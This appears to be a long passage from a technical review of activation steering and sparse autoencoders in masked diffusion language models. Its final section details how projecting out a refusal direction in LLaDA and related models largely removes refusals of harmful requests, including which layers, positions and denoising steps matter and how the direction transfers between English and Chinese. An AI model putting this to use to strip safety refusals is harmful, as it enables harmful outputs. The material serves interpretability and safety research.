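These results suggest that the groups contrasted to build a concept vector should be matched by denoising progress, but they do not test this. A direct test would build the same vector from matched and unmatched groups and compare the effects of steering with each. Because masked and visible tokens differ, it may also help to match the groups by position type.

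Some methods already contrast texts at matching stages of denoising. *ILRR* (2026) steers towards a reference text and masks that text again at every step, so the model processes both texts at the same stage. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, masked the texts in both of their classes at several rates. They also trained their sparse autoencoders on activations from all masking rates, because they had found that activations shift with the rate. In their experiments, concentrating the steering on the steps where an attribute forms usually preserved text quality better than steering equally at every step. This result is evidence about when to apply a steering direction, but it doesn't show how much matching the stages improves the direction itself.

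Matching also can't help if the concept's direction changes during the run, because an average over all steps might fit none of them well. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies a single refusal direction, taken from prompts, at every step and layer, which assumes that one direction works well enough throughout.

Results from image generators give that assumption some support. In *SHIFT* (2026), a steering vector computed only at the first step worked as well as separate vectors for each step. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had changed the average outputs of a model's blocks at different sampling steps. Dividing the steps into two bins kept 83% to 94% of the change's energy (its squared size) that eight bins kept. But image generators usually receive the noise level as an input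 and have no mask tokens, so their directions may be more stable than those in LLaDA or Dream.

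## Sparse features and concept steering at every denoising step

Averaging vectors from labelled examples gives a direction for a concept the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions, called features, without labels by learning a dictionary from which it can rebuild a model's vectors. *DLM-Scope* (Wang et al., February 2026) trained SAEs on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, then used the features for steering, comparing decoding orders, and comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

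### Separate dictionaries for masked and visible positions

An SAE encodes a residual-stream vector x as a list of feature strengths h, then decodes the list into a copy x̂:

h = TopK(ReLU(W_E · x + b_E))

x̂ = W_D · h + b_D

ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest ones. Each column of W_D is the direction v for one feature, and the copy x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. Each dictionary has about 16,000 features, roughly four times the number of dimensions in the vectors. The limit on active features is meant to make each feature correspond to a single recognisable pattern.

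Dictionaries for autoregressive models are trained on activations from intact text. For a diffusion model, Wang and colleagues instead masked each text at a random rate, ran the model on it once and saved the activations. They trained one dictionary on masked positions and another on visible ones, since activations differ between the two.

The researchers trained SAEs at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 of Dream and layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 26 and 30 of LLaDA, and at the same depths in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison. They trained each SAE on 150 million tokens of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. Random masking hides different positions than a real denoising run does, a mismatch that He and colleagues blamed for lost answers. The SAEs may therefore fit real denoising states less well than they fit randomly masked text.

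To label a feature, the researchers showed GPT-4o mini the passages that activated it most and asked for a one-sentence description. The model then used the description to guess which unmarked passages activated the feature. A feature for the letters "ht" scored 1.00, and one for the Internet of Things scored 0.93. One for single-letter variables in LaTeX, a typesetting language, scored 0.71, but only 4 of its 14 test passages activated the feature, so guessing that none did would have scored the same.

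*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes tests on networks with randomised weights. In several settings, features from those networks scored about as well on average as features from trained ones. Even high scores therefore need a control, because a good description can reflect structure already in the text rather than anything the network learned.

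### Reconstruction, and a loss that falls

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of the copies by explained variance:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

A perfect copy scores 1. Scores rose as the researchers allowed more active features. Early and middle layers of LLaDA reached high scores with a moderate number of active features, while deeper layers needed more.

The formula inflates the score because it divides by the vectors' length rather than their spread around the mean. Suppose the only two vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1). An SAE that always returns (10, 0) misses the only difference between them, yet it scores 1 − 1/101 = 0.99. Dividing by the spread around the mean would give a score of 0.

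A more practical test replaces x with x̂ at one layer, runs the remaining layers and measures the change in the loss on masked tokens. Replacing a vector with an imperfect copy should raise the loss, and in Qwen2.5 it generally did. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, the loss fell when only a few features were active.

Wang and colleagues report this drop but don't test an explanation. One possible explanation is that a copy with few active features keeps only the common patterns in a vector, and later layers may do better without the rest. This would fit the LLaDA results, where the change in loss moved towards zero as the number of active features grew.

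Another possible explanation is lower confidence. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a disturbance that makes the model less confident can lower the loss without improving any of its top guesses. The training text may also contribute, because the SAEs were trained on the same corpus that supplied the test passages and could pull vectors towards what is typical there. But the Qwen2.5 SAEs had the same advantage, so this would explain the difference only if it helped diffusion models more.

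Diffusion models also seem to tolerate some kinds of damage well. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that masking attention sinks, the positions that attract a large share of the attention, barely affected diffusion models but strongly affected autoregressive ones. Such tolerance could explain why the loss doesn't rise, but not why it falls.

Three controls would help explain the lower loss. Adding random errors of the same size would test whether the content of the copy matters. Counting correct top guesses alongside the loss would test the confidence explanation, and repeating the measurement on a different text collection would test the influence of the training data. Without these controls, the lower loss isn't evidence of a good dictionary. A faithful copy would leave the loss unchanged, so a drop means the copy differs from the original in a way that affects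 the output.

### Steering with a single feature

Wang and colleagues steered with a feature by adding its direction at each of 30 denoising steps while the model wrote a 30-token continuation of a neutral opening such as "Once upon a time." They steered all positions in Dream but only the still-masked positions in LLaDA, so the main results can't show which choice works better.

In a smaller trial on Dream, they steered only the positions where the feature was most active. Steering five positions with a feature that responds to audio terms produced a story opening in which the narrator adjusts the audio. With fifteen positions, most of the sentence was about speakers, channels and volume.

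They scored each feature with three numbers:

C = (concept score after − concept score before) / scale

P = (perplexity before − perplexity after) / perplexity before

S = C + 0.3 · P

The scale brings C into the range from −1 to 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so P is positive when steering makes the text more predictable.

At layer 27, Dream's dictionary for visible positions has C = 0.33 and P = 0.18, meaning perplexity fell by 18%. Its combined score is 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.38. The dictionary for masked positions scores 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.29. At the same layer, Qwen2.5 scores 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.19 ≈ −0.03 (the published score is −0.02, presumably because of rounding). All scores below are for 80 active features.

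| Layer | Qwen2.5: C | Qwen2.5: S | Dream, masked dictionary: C | Dream, masked dictionary: S | Dream, visible dictionary: C | Dream, visible dictionary: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
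| 27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Qwen2.5 has the best combined score at layer 14, where steering with Dream's visible dictionary raised perplexity by 64%. Qwen2.5 also has a higher concept score than Dream at layers 1 and 5. Dream leads in the combined score at those two layers only because steering reduces its fluency less, so its lead depends on the 0.3 weight used in that score.

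Wang and colleagues write that diffusion models typically score 2 to 10 times as high as autoregressive models in deep layers. Dream's better dictionary scores only 1.6 times as high as Qwen2.5's at layer 23, and the ratio at layer 27 is not meaningful because Qwen2.5's score is negative. LLaDA fits the claim better, scoring 0.20 and 0.17 at layer 26, compared with 0.04 for LLaMA-3.

A few ruined outputs can also dominate an average combined score, because perplexity can rise without limit. LLaMA-3 scored −2.29 at layer 1 with a concept gain of 0.08, which implies that perplexity rose almost ninefold.

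Someone steering either model would pick its best layer, which gives 0.15 for Qwen2.5 (layer 23) and 0.38 for Dream (layer 27). Of the 0.23 difference, only 0.05 comes from the concept score and 0.18 comes from perplexity. The claim that steering works better on the diffusion model therefore depends mainly on whether the steering strength was comparable and whether perplexity measured fluency.

### Strength, dose and fluency

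Steering all 30 response positions at each of 30 denoising steps adds the steering vector 30 × 30 = 900 times. Steering only the masked positions adds it 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 times, if the model unmasks one token per step. Steering an autoregressive model as it writes 30 tokens adds it 30 times, once for each new token.

These counts exaggerate the difference, because in Dream and LLaDA steering at one step affects later steps only through the tokens it helps to select. Steering can favour tokens that fit the concept at every denoising step, but only once per token in an autoregressive model.

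Wang and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps in Dream while steering with a feature for bounds and limits. The text kept returning to thresholds and cutoffs with 10 steps, but mentioned an upper limit only once with 50. This suggests that the effect doesn't grow with the number of times the feature is added. However, these are single examples, and a 10-step run fills about three tokens at a time, which can itself cause repetition.

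The strength α is hard to match too. Wang and colleagues say they used the same range for both kinds of model, but their list of settings gives 2.0 for Qwen2.5 and 1.0 to 3.0 for Dream. Even an equal α can have a different relative effect if the vectors in one model are longer. It would be fairer to plot concept gain against lost fluency for each model over a wide range of strengths and compare the curves.

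Perplexity is a poor guide to fluency when text repeats itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues compared perplexity with fluency ratings from a language model. The two measures agreed well for Dream and two smaller diffusion models, with absolute rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.88. For LLaDA, the correlation was 0.21 in magnitude and had the wrong sign, because strong steering produced repetitive text with very low perplexity.

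*ILRR*, which steers LLaDA towards a reference text, reports a similar case. Replacing an ordinary reference with a highly repetitive one lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 3.5, but also lowered fluency from 4.2 to 2.1 out of 5. The 18% fall in perplexity at Dream's layer 27 might therefore come partly from repetition. Zhou and colleagues' results make this less likely for Dream than for LLaDA, but fluency ratings would settle the question.

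### Do sparse features beat simple vectors?

*DLM-Scope* compares SAE features in diffusion models with those in autoregressive models, but not with a plain difference in means. For autoregressive models, the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a more recent case in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means steering scored 84.5 with the raw vectors and 42.3 with SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

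Zhou and colleagues made the comparison for diffusion models. Starting from ten neutral openings, they steered towards positive sentiment, sports as a topic and informal style. For each attribute, they took the 20 features per layer whose activity differed most between two labelled sets of texts, relative to the spread within each set, and shifted those features together. They measured control by a classifier's confidence and used a language model to rate fluency from 1 to 5. The table averages over the three attributes.

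| Method | LLaDA: confidence | LLaDA: fluency | Dream: confidence | Dream: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.1% | 3.56 | 30.8% | 3.75 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 63.6% | 3.15 | 54.1% | 3.57 |
| Difference in means | 52.8% | 3.41 | 95.5% | 2.96 |
| SAE features, every step | 95.0% | 2.56 | 99.5% | 2.05 |
| SAE features, adaptive schedule | 84.8% | 2.97 | 98.8% | 2.21 |

In Dream, the simple vector scored four points lower on confidence than the SAE but kept much more of the fluency, so there is little reason to prefer the SAE for a single attribute. With two or three attributes at once, SAE steering at every step scored higher on confidence by a wider margin (95.3% against 84.7%), but its fluency was again lower (1.69 against 2.23).

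In LLaDA, SAE features gave far more control than the simple vector. For each method, Zhou and colleagues chose the strength with the highest confidence among those that kept at least half of the unsteered fluency. At its chosen strength, the simple vector had a fluency of 3.41, far above the minimum of 1.78. Either stronger settings stopped helping, or the shared range of strengths, from 1 to 20, was too low for this vector. Testing strengths above 20 would distinguish these explanations.

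### Steering when the attribute forms

The adaptive schedule in the table applies most of the push at the steps where an attribute normally appears. Zhou and colleagues recorded the chosen features during unsteered runs, divided the runs into blocks and calculated the share f of the total growth in activity that fell in each block. The weight for block b is

w(b) = f(b) / max f

The block with the fastest growth gets the full strength. A block with half as much growth gets half.

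An idealised calculation gives the reason. Let sₜ be the effect of a unit push at step t and cₜ its cost in quality, with the cost growing as the square of the push. For a fixed total cost, the largest effect comes from making the push at each step proportional to sₜ / cₜ. If all steps cost the same, the squared advantage over a constant push is

ρ² = N · Σ sₜ² / (Σ sₜ)²

for N steps. With four steps and effects of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 4 × 0.52 = 2.08, so ρ is 1.44 and the same loss of quality buys 44% more effect. If all four effects are equal, ρ is 1. The calculation assumes that effects simply add up across steps, which is doubtful when each step changes the text for the next.

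Its main prediction is that attributes with more concentrated growth gain more from the schedule. In LLaDA and the two smaller models, the ranking of the three attributes by gain matched the prediction exactly. In Dream it matched only partly, but Dream's attributes have almost the same growth profile, so there is little difference to rank them by. The adaptive schedule gave significantly better quality than the next-best SAE schedule in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

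Features grow at very different times in the two large models. In LLaDA's deepest measured layer, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features fell in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all growth fell in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this pattern from the autoregressive model it was built from, but they don't test this. *ILRR* found early steering more effective than late steering in LLaDA, which fits the sentiment result, but the same may not be true of Dream.

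### Sentiment, style and topic with ordinary vectors

Several studies from 2026 steer without an SAE. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) tested a difference in means and a transport map on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B. Adding a difference in means moves every vector by the same amount, while the transport map also adjusts the spread of each coordinate. Suppose a coordinate has mean 2 and spread 1 in ordinary text, and mean 5 and spread 2 in text with the concept. Adding the difference in means changes a value of 3 to 3 + (5 − 2) = 6, and the transport map changes it to 5 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 7.

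They generated 60-token texts, one token per step, from 300 prompts based on Amazon reviews. In LLaDA, they steered layers 9 to 24. Each score is the probability that a classifier gives to the target.

| Model and target | Decoding order | No steering | Difference in means | Transport map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, subjective style | by confidence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| LLaDA, subjective style | target-aware | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
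| Dream, negative sentiment | by confidence | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Dream, negative sentiment | target-aware | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

With the usual confidence-based order, the vectors had modest effects, and the transport map didn't help with subjective style. Each method ran at a single strength, so these figures don't show the best each can do. Perplexity hardly changed, and in Dream, steering with the difference in means lowered it from 7.0 to 6.4.

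The target-aware order leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only which of them become permanent. At every step, the program fills all masks with the current guesses and scores the resulting text with the classifier. It then deletes one guessed token at a time to find out how much each contributes to the target. Tokens rank by

r = λ · q + (1 − λ) · Δ

where q is the model's confidence and Δ the contribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table uses λ = 0.5. Suppose one token has q = 0.9 and Δ = 0.2, and another has q = 0.7 and Δ = 0.8. The confidence rule keeps the first token. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 0.55 and 0.75, so the program keeps the second.

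In Dream, this raised the unsteered score from 0.30 to 0.71, a larger change than either vector produced, while perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. The same classifier guided the choice and measured the result, which favours the method, but a separate sentiment classifier ranked the settings the same way. A random order raised perplexity much more and changed the target score far less.

This result makes other steering experiments harder to interpret. Adding a vector changes the model's confidence, which changes the order in which it generates tokens, and the order alone can shift sentiment. Some of a vector's apparent effect may therefore come from the change in order. Repeating the unsteered run's order during a steered run would separate this from the vector's direct effect.

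*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses an affine map, which rescales and shifts the vectors. The paper treats adding a vector and removing a direction as special cases of such a map. The method raised instruction-following accuracy across LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct, with gains including 6.5 and 11.9 percentage points.

A reference text can take the place of a fixed vector. At chosen layers and steps, *ILRR* applies

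h′ = h + α · (A(reference) − A(text so far))

where A averages vectors over neighbouring positions to blur individual words and keep the general character of the passage. On LLaDA's base model, the share of 50-token continuations with positive sentiment reached 100%, compared with 69.4% for the best method that samples several candidates and keeps the promising ones. Among the most toxic prompts in a standard collection, steering with 20 shared safe references cut toxic continuations from 40.9% to 8.0%.

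In a separate test, shuffling the words of the reference reduced the share of positive continuations from 97.3% to 61.3%, so the signal depends partly on word order. Dropping half of the words reduced the share to 45.3%. Middle and late layers worked best.

### Editing a finished text

A masked diffusion model can also steer a text that already exists, by masking some of its words and filling them in again. Diandaru, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *TimpaTeks*, did this with LLaDA's base model for film reviews and for short passages about cats or dogs. They averaged the vectors for each concept, scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted them. A token's probability of being masked depends on how well its vector lines up with the resulting direction:

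p = σ(−similarity / τ)

Tokens that point away from the new concept are more likely to be masked. The model then refills the masked positions with the concept direction added. At τ = 0.5, a setting from one of their illustrations, tokens with similarities of −0.1 and 0.1 are masked with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Unless similarities are large, this is close to masking half of the text at random. A much smaller τ makes the choice nearly deterministic.

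In one example, a "fun, clever twist" on fairy tales became a "fun, horrible twist", and most of the surrounding sentence stayed the same. In another, a cat became a dog that wagged its tail but still purred.

Diandaru et al. asked three colleagues to compare 50 successful edits from each dataset with rewrites that the same model produced from a prompt. For film reviews, the judges preferred the steered version's sentence structure in 46, 49 and 45 cases. For cats and dogs, they preferred the prompted version in 41, 49 and 48 cases, because it usually just swapped the animal's name. The base model was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting is a weak baseline for film reviews, the harder task.

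A search over single layers found the strongest effects at roughly layers 20 to 32. The main experiments instead used settings chosen by trial and error (layers 16, 25 and 31 together for film reviews), which worked better than those from the search. The search also found that 20 examples per concept were enough to produce the best sentiment vector, and that a vector made from the single words "love" and "hate" did much worse.

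### Feature turnover under three decoding orders

The order of decoding can change a text's sentiment, so it should also be detectable in the features. Wang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the next position to decode, running Dream on 800 GSM8K questions with 128 steps and one token per step.

| Decoding order | Rule for the next position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any masked position | 8% |
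| Margin | largest gap between the top two probabilities | 56% |
| Entropy | lowest entropy | 59% |

At each position, they listed the strongest features and compared the list with the one from the previous step:

J = shared features / features in either list

If two lists of five features share four, J is 4/6, or 0.67. They calculated J separately for positions that were still masked and positions already filled.

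Under the random order, the lists changed little from step to step. Under the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more early in the run and then settled. In deep layers, features kept changing even after a token was filled in, which is possible because the token's vector still depends on new text on both sides. The strongest feature mostly stayed the same under all three orders, so the changes were mainly among weaker features.

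Wang and colleagues suggest that this turnover could be a useful signal of accuracy and guide the design of decoding orders. Three orders are too few to support that, especially as two of them have similar rules and accuracy. The orders also produce different partial texts. A token chosen for high confidence often completes a phrase and gives the model a lot of information about neighbouring gaps, while a randomly chosen one may be isolated. This difference in partial texts would change the features and improve the answer without either causing the other.

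LLaDA offers a way to test whether turnover depends on the unmasking order or on accuracy. *Learning Unmasking Policies* found that, without blocks, LLaDA did better on GSM8K with random remasking than with low-confidence remasking. If low-confidence remasking still produced more turnover in that setting, turnover would reflect the order and not the accuracy. Another test would be to compare right and wrong answers under a single order. Showing that turnover matters for the answer would require suppressing or increasing it directly.

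### From the base model to the instruction-tuned model

Training dozens of SAEs for every new version of a model takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on Dream's base model still work after instruction tuning. They trained a second set on the instruction-tuned model with identical settings, then inserted both sets into that model and compared how well they reconstructed its activations and how much they changed its loss.

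From layer 1 to layer 23, the two dictionaries behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the other one. The gap was large when the instruction-tuned model wrote its own 30-token answers, the setting closest to normal use. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base dictionary's deepest layer lacks directions that instruction tuning made important. In their summary for ICML 2026, they say the features "mostly remain useful" after tuning.

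A similar loss means that both dictionaries can rebuild the vectors about equally well, but a given feature may still respond to different words in the two models or steer them differently. Checking the old descriptions on the tuned model and repeating the steering with base features would test this directly. The failure at layer 27 is a practical problem either way, because single-feature steering of Dream scored highest there.

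## The refusal direction in masked diffusion models

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, usually with a stock phrase. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of LLaDA's safe responses to one standard set of harmful requests followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." This uniform wording makes refusals easy to count, so refusal is a convenient behaviour for testing whether a model depends on a single direction. Unlike concept steering, which mostly adds a direction, the main refusal experiments remove one.

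### The finding in autoregressive models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They did this separately at each layer and for each of the fixed chat-template tokens that follow a request. They then used a second set of requests to choose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect on the model's behaviour.

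Removing the chosen direction at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. In these tests, the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later studies confirm that one direction has a large effect but dispute that refusal has only one. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of these studies. One found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. The other distinguished a harmfulness direction, found in the request itself, from a refusal direction, found at the markers after the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven types of refusal, with a component common to all of them.

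In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this kind of simple steering becomes less reliable when the model writes a chain of thought.

### Removing the direction from LLaDA

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues applied the method to diffusion models in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, first released in December 2025 and later revised. They obtained the direction from one pass over each prompt alone, without denoising. Appending a fully masked response did not improve the results. During generation, they projected the direction out of the activations at every position and layer at each denoising step.

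The table gives two scores for the responses to 100 harmful requests. The refusal score is the percentage of responses containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The safety score is the percentage that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified as safe. "Before" and "after" refer to where the marker token that supplied the direction sits relative to the request.

| Model | Refusals: unchanged | Before | After | Safe: unchanged | Before | After |
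|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 97 | 4 | 0 | 99 | 19 | 16 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98 | 6 | 7 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| MMaDA-8B | 26 | 12 | 16 | 50 | 25 | 31 |

Refusal almost disappeared in both LLaDA models. MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images, refused only 26% of the requests to begin with, so there was less to remove. Its drop to 16% is less than two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, but the fall in its safety score is clearer.

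The refusal score doesn't separate useful answers from empty or garbled ones, so the safety score matters too. But a low safety score doesn't guarantee a coherent answer. In one published example, LLaDA-1.5 responded to a request about hospital records by explaining where to place a fire alarm.

The result shows that LLaDA's refusals depend on information along this direction, but it doesn't show what that information represents. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along the direction and harmless ones average 1. Projecting out the direction sets both to 0, so later layers can no longer use the difference. That difference might encode whether the model will refuse, whether the request is harmful, or just which topics harmful requests tend to cover.

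*ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this ambiguity in its own refusal vector by contrasting harmful requests that a model refuses with ones it answers. Since both groups are harmful, much of what they share cancels out. LLaDA answers too few direct harmful requests to make this contrast easy, but MMaDA should both refuse and answer enough of them.

### Template tokens before the request

In an autoregressive model, a marker before the request is useless for finding a refusal direction. The causal mask makes its vector a function of the tokens up to that point:

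hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ)

The template puts the same tokens there in every prompt, so the vector is identical for harmful and harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages is exactly zero.

LLaDA has no causal mask, so a marker before the request can carry information about it. Using the direction from such a marker left LLaDA-8B refusing 4 of 100 requests, compared with none for the direction from a marker after the request. This difference could easily be chance. In MMaDA, the direction from the earlier marker did slightly better.

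This finding concerns where information about the request is available. It doesn't show that LLaDA normally uses the early markers when it refuses, because the researchers removed the resulting direction from all positions. Removing it only at those markers would test whether LLaDA does.

### When the removal matters

To find which denoising steps matter, Shnaidman and colleagues removed the refusal direction during only some of them and measured LLaDA-8B's safety score. Removing it during the first few steps of each block had the strongest effect, and adding more steps gave diminishing returns. Removing it during the last few steps had little effect until the period was extended back to fairly early steps.

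They also removed the direction at regular intervals. The effect shrank as the interval grew and levelled off at about five steps, which suggests that removing the direction at the first step produced most of the effect. Limiting the removal to the early steps of the first block worked about as well as repeating it in every block.

LLaDA recomputes the prompt's vectors at every step, so the direction was fully available again once the researchers stopped removing it. The model still didn't return to refusing. Since LLaDA passes only text between steps, the words already in place must have carried the effect forward. The direction apparently helps determine how the response opens, and the opening then shapes the rest.

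Refusals form at the same stage without intervention. Wang and colleagues tracked the words "sorry" and "can't" in LLaDA and Dream and found that they were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Early steps and opening words are hard to separate here because block decoding starts at the beginning of the response. The left-to-right tendency that Guo and Tan observed in LLaDA adds to the overlap.

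One of Wang and colleagues' experiments does separate them. Using the base models, which answer most harmful requests, they placed a refusal sentence in the response before the first denoising step and varied only its position. The table shows the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | No sentence | At the start | One eighth in | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
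|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

The inserted refusal was present from the first step in every case, so timing can't explain the differences between positions. Position matters a lot on its own, especially in Dream, where a refusal placed three quarters of the way in changed little. In LLaDA, even that position halved the share of unsafe responses. Some of this effect may be an artefact, since the classifier could have judged a response safer because it contained the inserted refusal.

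The same researchers also fixed a single refusal word at a chosen step and found that the benefit was mostly gone after step 8. But they intervened only if the word was already the model's top guess at some position. If that happens less often at later steps, they changed fewer runs there, which alone would shrink the average effect.

Like correct answers in LLaDA, refusals can appear during denoising and then vanish. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal-related token was at some step the top guess for one of the first 16 positions. The signal lasted 7.4 steps on average, compared with 21.3 in safe responses. Wang and colleagues had filtered out tokens that were also common in responses to harmless requests, but those requests were all programming problems. Ordinary conversational openings may have passed the filter and inflated the 98% figure, so the difference in duration is better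 evidence.

### Which layers matter

Shnaidman and colleagues also tested removing the direction from only some of LLaDA's 32 layers. Removing it from layers 1 to 8, or even 1 to 16, barely changed the model's behaviour. Removal from layers 9 to 24 produced most of the full effect, while removal from layers 25 to 32 did much less. Removal from only the layer the direction came from had a partial effect.

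Removing the direction in layers 9 to 24 worked, but removing it in layers 1 to 16 did not, which suggests that removal in layers 17 to 24 is important. The earlier layers may still help recognise a harmful request. If removal stops at layer 16, later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream from other information in the vectors. Continuing the removal into the later layers prevents this.

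In the first version of the paper, projecting the direction out of an attention sublayer's output had the smallest effect, and projecting it out of the residual stream after a feed-forward sublayer had the largest. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers, so removing the direction from a single sublayer's output leaves those contributions unchanged.

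The middle-to-late range isn't specific to refusal either. Diandaru and colleagues found that sentiment effects were strongest in an overlapping range. Many vectors may have the most influence on LLaDA's output at these depths.

### Reading the request or writing the response

The first version of the paper used 64 harmful requests and a separate direction for each layer, averaged over all prompt tokens. It compared removal at prompt positions, at response positions and at both. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

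| Positions changed | Refusals out of 64 | Judged safe out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 62 |
| Prompt | 1 | 28 |
| Response | almost none | 61 |
| Prompt and response | almost none | 19 |

The safe count fell by 43 responses, and removing the direction at the prompt positions accounts for 34 of them. Removing it at the response positions eliminated the stock phrases but hardly changed the safe count, because the model often wrote empty or nearly empty responses. In the revised version, which used a single direction for all layers, removal at the response positions had little effect on either score. The prompt positions matter more in both versions.

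Much of the effect may therefore come from how the model processes the request, with the intermediate denoising states playing a smaller part. The direction came from a pass that involved no denoising, which fits this view. The early timing also fits, because if the model treats the request as harmless during the first few steps, it starts an answer and later steps continue it.

The mechanism could resemble one that *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found in autoregressive models. There, refusal steering mainly changed the information that attention copies between positions. Changes in which positions attention selects mattered little, since freezing all attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. In LLaDA, response positions read from the prompt at every step, so changing the prompt's vectors would change what those positions copy.

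"Reading the request" could mean recognising that it is harmful or deciding to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) examined the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found them closely coupled in the middle layers but much further apart in late layers. If LLaDA is similar, removing a direction from its middle layers would disturb both recognition and refusal. Asking the model to classify requests as harmful or harmless with the direction removed would help to separate the two.

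Another possible explanation for the weak effect at response positions is that they represent the same information along a different direction from the prompt positions. Shnaidman and colleagues took their direction from prompt vectors, so removing it at response positions would then miss that information.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence that states at response positions can influence whether a response is safe. Lee, Han and Kim computed a direction from masked response positions and added it at masked positions to make responses safer. On LLaDA-8B, with prompts designed to get around its refusals, 63.4% of responses were unsafe under their full method and 73.5% without the steering. This doesn't show that states at response positions normally control refusal.

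Lee and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise harmful responses from the vectors of the first completed block. Its AUC was 0.988 for LLaDA and 0.992 for Dream, but the completed block contains visible text, so the classifier may largely be detecting harmful words. The researchers also compared token vectors with a harmful direction as the block was generated, and the similarity was weak early and strong late. Removal has the opposite timing, with a stronger effect early. A plausible reason is that the late similarity reflects content already written, whereas early removal changes what the model will write.

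A fairer comparison would compute one refusal direction from the prompt and another from the masked response, then remove each direction at both places. If removal at the prompt still had the larger effect for both directions, the case that refusal depends mainly on how the model processes the prompt would be much stronger.

### Transfer between English and Chinese

LLaDA's training data was mainly English, Chinese and code. Shnaidman and colleagues machine-translated their requests into Chinese, then tested each language's refusal direction on requests in the other language. The English direction reduced the safety score on Chinese requests from 99% to 31%, and the Chinese direction reduced it on English requests from 100% to 9%. The best directions for the two languages also came from nearby layers and markers.

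Refusals fell as well, from 97% to 1% in Chinese and from 86% to 3% in English, but these figures are less reliable. In the main experiment, the unchanged model had refused 97% of the English requests, with a safety score of 99%. Those two figures now appear for Chinese, so the Chinese and English baselines may have been swapped. The published list of refusal phrases is also only in English, so it would miss refusals in Chinese. The large drops in the safety score don't depend on that list.

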